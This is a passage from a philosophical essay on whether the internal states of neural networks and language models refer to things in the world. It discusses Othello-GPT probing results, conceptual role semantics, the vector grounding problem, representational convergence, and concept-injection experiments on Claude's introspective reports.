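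Vafa and colleagues raised a different doubt in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They took a network that had learned to predict moves from 1 million games and trained it further to output the board. The network often recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. Many different boards allow the same moves, and Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network tends to treat such boards alike. For example, if only one square is empty and a move there is legal, most of the discs could change colour without making that move illegal.

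This result does not necessarily contradict the probes that are right about more than 99 per cent of squares. Probes measure what someone can read from a finished network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what a network builds on when it learns a new task. Their network had also learned from far fewer games than the main version of Othello-GPT. Even so, their result is a reason not to assume that a complete board guides everything the network does.

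It also makes the meaning of the states less clear. A state that helps to pick out legal moves might mean that one of my discs is on D5, or only that D5 can serve as one end of a trap. This resembles the dispute about whether a frog's signal means food or something small and dark.

*MetaOthello* gives some support to the reading in terms of discs. Its networks learned several sets of rules, under which the same board can allow different moves. The researchers used the directions a probe had found for ordinary Othello to edit boards in a variant of the game. These edits steered the network about as accurately as edits based on the variant's own probe. If the states only sorted boards by their legal moves in ordinary Othello, it would be hard to explain why the same directions worked under other rules.

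Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid using probes. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2 and Mistral, on Othello moves. When trained on all the generated games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When a model had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent.

Yuan and Søgaard then compared models in pairs, looking for a way to map one model's activations onto the other's. Even with no information about which activations came from the same position, they found mappings with similarity scores between 72.6 and 97.2 per cent. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier experiments.

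We find this evidence weaker. Two networks can resemble each other without either containing a board, and Yuan and Søgaard didn't change any activations to see whether the moves changed. The models they compared had also learned from only 20,000 games. Those trained on generated games still predicted illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time, so what they had in common wasn't a reliable board. The result does suggest that networks with different designs learn similar things from the same lists of moves.

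### Representation, instruction or both

The board state in Othello-GPT is both a representation and an instruction to later layers. It is an instruction in the sense of the operational-meaning claim, because it makes later layers favour some moves over others. But its effects change with the position, so listing them doesn't tell us what it means, as it should if the board state were *only* an instruction. After the opening C5, "mine at D5" adds B5, D3 and F5 to the predictions and removes C6. In another position, the same 512 numbers will add and remove different moves. These effects are alike in being right for a board where the player to move has a disc on D5.

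A defender of the operational claim can say that the instruction is conditional: predict the moves that would be legal if D5 were mine. This is a fair description, but it mentions the board. Smith distinguished what an expression stands for from what happens when a machine processes it. Here we can't describe the processing briefly and accurately without saying what the expression stands for.

The borrowed-meaning claim also fits this case badly. People chose the game and the training task, but nobody assigned a meaning to any of the activations. The network was already using this encoding when researchers started looking for it, and the encoding would have worked the same way if they had continued to believe that it represented black and white.

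However, the network learned about the game only from lists of moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that we match each item in a list with a square by convention. The lists don't fully determine this convention. If we rotate the board 180 degrees, C5 becomes F4 and H6 becomes A3, but every legal game is still legal. The number 58 could therefore stand for A3 just as well as H6, as long as we change all the other squares to match. The 20 million random games also never took place on a real board. The experiments show that the network's states match the structure of the game, but they don't test whether those states refer to anything outside the lists.

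## What a language model's internal vectors refer to

A language model learns from text much as Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves, by predicting what comes next. The random Othello games were never played on a real board, but many of the people who write about Paris have been there. When a language model processes the word "Paris", a pattern of numbers becomes active inside it. The pattern might stand for the city, for the word, or for nothing until somebody reads the output.

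### How "Paris" becomes a pattern

The model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a *vector*. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each vector has 4,096 numbers, which are random before training. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, as the activations did in Othello-GPT. The model uses the last vector to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.

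"Paris" and "Rome" occur in similar sentences, so training moves their vectors closer together. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that this makes vectors less arbitrary than classical symbols. The dog program would work just as well with 18 in place of 17, but an arbitrary new vector for "Paris" would spoil the model's predictions. The vector for "Paris" also changes with context. After "the train from Lyon to", it has to help predict words about a city, but after "Helen of Troy ran away with", words about a prince.

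Researchers disagree about which part of the pattern is the vehicle. A neuron is a single unit with one activation. A direction is a fixed combination of many activations, like the 512 numbers for "mine at D5" in Othello-GPT. Some researchers try to read neurons one at a time, while others look for directions because they think neurons often mix unrelated concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's Claude models. When they strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. A neuron is also a direction, one along which only a single number changes, so the disagreement is about whether single-neuron directions are the best ones to read.

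Word order complicates both views. If a model simply added up one vector for each concept, "from Paris to Rome" and "from Rome to Paris" would give the same total. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested a different method. It assigns a vector to each word and to each position in the sentence. For each word, it multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in its position's vector. It then adds up the results for all the words and converts the total into a single vector.

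McCoy and colleagues found that this recipe closely approximates the internal patterns of seven language models. When they used it to move "clever" to a new position in the pattern for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". So the vehicle in our example may be something like "Paris as destination", which the model builds from reusable parts. That would make the vectors more like the nodes of a semantic network than they look, and we can ask what connects them with things, as we did with the nodes.

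### A word's place among other words

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, because meaning connects words to something outside language. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can take one person's place. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

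Language models now give sensible answers to requests like this, so the octopus example is no longer a good guide to what a system can say after learning only from text. But Bender and Koller's claim about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus answering badly. The permutation result gives their claim some support, since sentences alone can't determine what the names in them refer to.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied that meaning doesn't have to start from reference. On their view, a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and language models probably capture important aspects of that role. The philosopher Ned Block gave an influential version of this theory in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), where he defined a symbol's *conceptual role* as its part in reasoning and decisions.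 For example, from "She is in Paris" we can infer "She is in France" and rule out "She is in Rome".

Block remarks that philosophers called this approach conceptual role semantics, while cognitive scientists called it procedural semantics, and that neither group mentioned the other. He divides meaning into two parts, which lets the theory avoid Fodor's objection that procedures inside a machine can't explain how words connect with the world. *Narrow meaning* is conceptual role, and depends only on what is in the head. *Wide meaning* depends on which things the words refer to.

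Block imagines a teenager whose hero is Michael Jackson. On a distant planet she has an exact double, whose hero is a different man with the same name and looks. The girls' thoughts about their heroes have the same narrow meaning but refer to different men.

Suppose the distant planet also has a city called Paris, and people there have written the same sentences as people here. If their engineers train a network exactly as ours did, it will end up with the same weights, so the pattern for "Paris" will play the same role in both networks. Suppose too that the tower in the other Paris is ten metres shorter than its builders said, and nobody has ever measured it. Both networks produce the sentence "The tower in Paris is 330 metres tall" by the same steps, but the sentence is true only of our Paris.

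Conceptual role therefore can't settle what the pattern refers to. In Block's theory, an external factor, such as causal connections, determines reference. Piantadosi and Hill could therefore be right that language models have narrow meaning even if nothing in them refers to Paris.

Fodor doubted that narrow meaning was meaning. He accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", since taking the colour away from redness doesn't leave colourless redness. Block thinks this is a dispute about words, and that narrow meaning is worth studying because it helps explain what people do. For example, the two teenagers would buy tickets for their heroes' concerts for the same reasons.

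A more serious difficulty is deciding which differences in role are differences in meaning. If we count only inferences that hold by definition, and leave out facts like cats being able to purr, "cat" and "dog" have the same role. If we count every inference, "Paris" has a different meaning in two language models that give different figures for the city's population. Block suggests measuring how similar two meanings are instead of asking whether they are the same. This would suit vectors, since researchers already measure how similar they are.

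Block's conceptual roles also include links to perception and action. A text-only model has only text in place of both, so its pattern for "Paris" has at best part of the role that the concept has for someone who can recognise the Eiffel Tower or get off a train at the right station.

### A name with a history

In *Do language models' words refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen look for the external factor in the history of words. They draw on the view that a name refers to something because of how a community has used it. Block mentions that one person can learn from another to refer to Napoleon, even if most of what the learner believes about him is false. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's input is made up of words with histories of this kind, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

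Their proposal handles the case of the two planets well, because each network's "Paris" traces back to people who lived in or visited the Paris on its own planet. It also explains why a model's output can be false and still be about Paris.

But a photocopier also produces the word "Paris" because of how people have used it, and hardly anyone would say that the photocopier itself refers to the city. Saul Kripke, who did much to develop the historical view, held that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they learned it from. It is disputed whether a language model has any such intention. We could drop the requirement and say that the printed word refers to the city no matter what produced it. That seems right for the word, but it is compatible with the claim that the word's meaning is borrowed, since the name in a printed atlas refers to Paris for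 the same reason. It also leaves open whether the pattern inside the model refers to anything.

### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (posted in 2023, final version published in February 2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask what a model's internal vectors themselves refer to. They separate five relations that people call "grounding". A representation can be linked to the senses, to other representations, to what speakers have in common, or to a body of knowledge such as an encyclopedia. Only the fifth relation, *referential grounding*, links it to the thing it is about. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also distinguishes referential grounding from the relations among a model's own representations. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026), Cojocariu agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but argues that the problem remains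 unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for the pattern to refer to Paris, drawn from theories like those of Dretske, Millikan and Shea. The pattern must carry information about Paris, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it *because* it carries this information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet. People wrote about Paris after seeing it, or after reading the words of others who had, so the text bears traces of the city. The chain from the city to the model is long, but most people know about quarks and ancient cities through long chains too.

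The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate job in training is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a model can do one job by means of another. Dretske's bacteria, for example, avoided oxygen by following a magnetic field. Their main evidence is the further training that companies give a chatbot after it has learned to predict text. In one method, judges compare two answers, and training makes the one they prefer more probable and the other less so.

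Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a question about the Pont Neuf in Paris, whose name means "new bridge". One is that it is the newest bridge over the Seine in the city, and the other, which is true, is that it is the oldest one still standing. If judges prefer the true answer, training strengthens the internal states that help produce it. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, these states then have the function of carrying information about the world, and the model can fail at this by producing a false statement. So a model that often gets its facts wrong can still have states that refer to things in the world.

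But the judges may never have seen the bridge, and if most of them trust its name, training will reward the false answer. We could then say that the model misrepresents the bridge, or that it correctly represents what the judges believe about the bridge. This is the disjunction problem again. A defender can reply that companies collect the judges' opinions because these usually match the facts. But then the content depends partly on what the companies want, just as a thing's borrowed meaning depends on its designer's purpose. On either reading, though, the state's content goes beyond patterns in text, because what judges believe about a bridge is also a fact about the world.

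Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text is sometimes enough by itself to give a network internal states that refer to the world. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network can save space by representing the situation instead of memorising the descriptions. For example, many sentences about embassies, elections and trains make sense because Paris is the capital of France. A network that stores this fact once can use it to predict words in all of them. Their clearest evidence is Othello-GPT, but they accept that a game has fixed rules and most text doesn't, so they expect prediction to produce such states only in limited domains.

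*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that even if a model's states track the world, they depend for their meaning on the people who wrote the training text, whose words already had meaning. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also holds that a language model has only derived aboutness, and compares it to a thermometer. Keshet says a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken.

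The pattern for "Paris" originally came from people's words, but as with the guide dog that recognises kerbs, that doesn't mean it depends on people to interpret it. The pattern helped produce the answer about the bridge before any researcher looked for it. A person who has never been to France also depends on other people's words for most of what they know about Paris. But that person has seen other cities and bridges, while a model that learns only from text depends on other people's words for everything. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call this a substantial difference.

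Wojciech Kryszak, a reader, raises a difficulty about simple devices in a comment on *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Engineers tune a controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady temperature, until its internal states guide it successfully. The controller therefore seems to meet the second condition just as well as a language model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they claim only that a model's states have content, not that the model understands anything or has a mind. But then the pattern for "Paris" would refer to the city only in the way a state of the controller refers to the oven's temperature.

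Their theory also implies that adding a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to refer to things in the world. A model that receives photographs of the Eiffel Tower may represent only patterns of pixels, unless training selected its states because they carry information about the tower. They see more promise in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what the robot sees and does with whether it succeeds. If a system that combines a language model with web search and other tools books a hotel room in Paris, it is also unclear whether the state that refers to the city belongs to the model, to a part that makes plans, or to the whole system over time.

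Finally, Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that the content of a model's internal states may not match any human concept. Journalists often write "Paris" to mean the French government, and negotiators use it to mean the 2015 climate agreement. A state that helps a model predict text might represent some mixture of the city, the government and the agreement that English has no word for.

### Can structure determine the content?

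A pattern's history would matter less if its relations to other patterns could determine what it represents. The pattern for "Paris" has many such relations. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes that could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama 2 models. A model whose patterns place Paris roughly between London and Lyon has something like a map, and a map with thousands of places would match few things other than the places themselves.

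In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) measured how far such relations determine what a network's parts represent. A string of bits can have many interpretations, as the four bytes did, but Lässig argues that a conscious state can't, because the experience of a red square can't also be the experience of a green triangle. Lässig defines ambiguity as *H*(*I* | *R*), the uncertainty about the interpretation *I* that remains when we know the representation *R*.

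The networks in the experiment were small and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to work out which was which from their relations alone:

1. For each pair of output neurons, calculate how similar their incoming weights are. This gives a table with ten rows and ten columns.
2. Make the same table for five other networks, with the neurons in the correct order, and average the five tables.
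3. Try all 3,628,800 possible orders of the shuffled neurons, and choose the one whose table is closest to the average.

This could work because some digits look more alike than others. A handwritten 4, for instance, looks more like a 9 than a 0. Lässig also trained a separate network, the decoder, to identify a neuron from the table. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Some of the digit networks learned in the ordinary way, and others learned with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step of training, in this case 20 per cent of those in the middle layers.

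| Digit networks | Correct by matching tables | Correct by trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 10% |
| Ordinary training | 38% | 25% |
| Dropout | 100% | 75% |

Ten equally likely digits give an uncertainty of about 3.3 bits. Matching the tables removed all of this uncertainty in the dropout networks, but up to 2.9 bits could remain in the ordinary networks. Having more relations to compare improved accuracy. With only two neurons, accuracy was at chance, because the first is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first. It rose to ten times chance as Lässig increased the number of neurons to ten.

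These results show that relations can carry a lot of information about content, but the method needs five networks whose output neurons someone has already identified. Similarly, the reader who put the names back on the map of the United States had to know the map already. Lässig replies that the method discovers structure instead of imposing it, and that it works across networks with different middle layers. That is a fair description of the structure, but people supplied the label "7", and any ten things with the same pattern of similarities would fit the table equally well.

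The measurements also rely on our knowing that the network is for digits. Lässig found that relations could reveal this as well. A decoder could distinguish dropout networks trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothes 99.8 per cent of the time, though it too had learned from labelled examples.

The difference between the two kinds of training is also a problem for the idea that structure determines content. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. If a neuron's content depended only on its relations to other neurons, the neuron for 7 would be much more ambiguous in an ordinary network than in a dropout network, even though it does the same job in both. It seems better to say that both neurons represent 7, because training connected both with handwritten sevens.

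A language model's pattern for "Paris" has far more relations than a digit neuron does, so it may allow far fewer other interpretations. But the network on the distant planet has exactly the same relations, so we can't tell from them which of the two cities the pattern refers to.

### Do networks converge on one picture of reality?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks improve, they come to represent things the same way because they all approximate a single reality. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and measure how similar the vectors for each pair of inputs are within each network. If "Paris" is close to "Rome" and far from "banana" in both networks, that counts towards a match. Huh and colleagues found that larger and better networks matched more closely, even when one worked with images and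 the other with text.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a re-test from the same year by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When they controlled for this, many of the similarities disappeared. They took the local matches that remained as evidence that networks share structure relevant to their tasks, not a complete picture of reality. They called this view "Aristotelian", in contrast with the "Platonic" one.

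Landau and Keren argue that even a real match wouldn't show what the patterns represent. The disjunction problem remains, because if a horse at dusk triggers the pattern for "dog" in two networks, comparing them doesn't show whether both have made a mistake. Landau and Keren say we would have to find out which parts of the network carry content, how later parts use them, and how they contribute to success or failure.

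Networks may also agree because they learned from the same text. If every website gave the same wrong height for the Eiffel Tower, we would expect language models to agree on that height. Agreement between two models is therefore evidence about what their training data have in common, but we would need to measure the tower independently to find out whether the data are right.

### Inserting a concept into Claude

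None of this shows whether the pattern for "Paris" means anything to the model that contains it. A person who suddenly thinks of Paris can usually say so. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models can report something comparable. To get a vector for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey asked a model to "Tell me about" the word, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that experimenters might insert a concept into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector at one layer while the model answered.

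A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an insertion before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order mattered because a model that had already mentioned the concept could have inferred the insertion from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an insertion, none of the released models gave a false alarm. Some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, gave many. Models that had learned only to predict text also gave false alarms fairly often, and none of them reported an insertion more often when there was one than when there wasn't.

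Many of the failures were plain misses, but some were odd. When the vector for "ocean" was inserted, one reply denied that there was an inserted thought and added that the ocean remained calm, so the vector had affected the words without producing a correct report.

Lindsey tested two simple explanations for the successes. One was that the vectors made the model more likely to say yes to any question, but they didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. The other was that the vectors made the model likely to mention the concept, and reporting an insertion was a way to do so. Lindsey therefore told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still reported the insertion in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

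The model may have a mechanism that responds when activations are unusual for the context. Once this mechanism has led the model to report an insertion, the vector can supply the concept's name in the ordinary way, by making related words more probable. An experiment with random vectors fits this explanation. When these were inserted at a high strength, the model reported an insertion in 9 of 100 trials, although the vectors matched no known concept. The concepts it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no obvious pattern.

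In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and put an unrelated word such as "bread" into its reply. When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also added the vector for "bread" to the activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often said it had meant to say the word and invented a reason for it. The model's answer therefore depended partly on a record of its earlier activity, which Lindsey could falsify.

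SHRDLU also answered questions about its own past by consulting an internal record, and did so much more reliably than Claude. Few people would conclude that the blocks meant anything to it. Claude's result is more surprising because nobody designed it to detect inserted vectors, whereas Winograd wrote the procedures that kept and read SHRDLU's record. The result is good evidence that parts of the model respond to its other internal states without help from an interpreter. But it doesn't show that getting the concept right matters to the model, which was Smith's stronger condition.

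A person's ability to report a thought presumably depends on mechanisms too, so calling the model's ability "one more mechanism" doesn't refute the claim that the vector means something to the model. What matters is what the mechanism does. Lindsey requires that, in genuine introspection, the model internally represent the state as its own, and says that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of such a representation. The paper also leaves open whether the models have experiences.

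Lindsey obtained each vector from a word and checked the model's answer against the same word, so the experiments test the connection between a vector and a word. They would give the same results for "Paris" on both planets, whichever city the word referred to.
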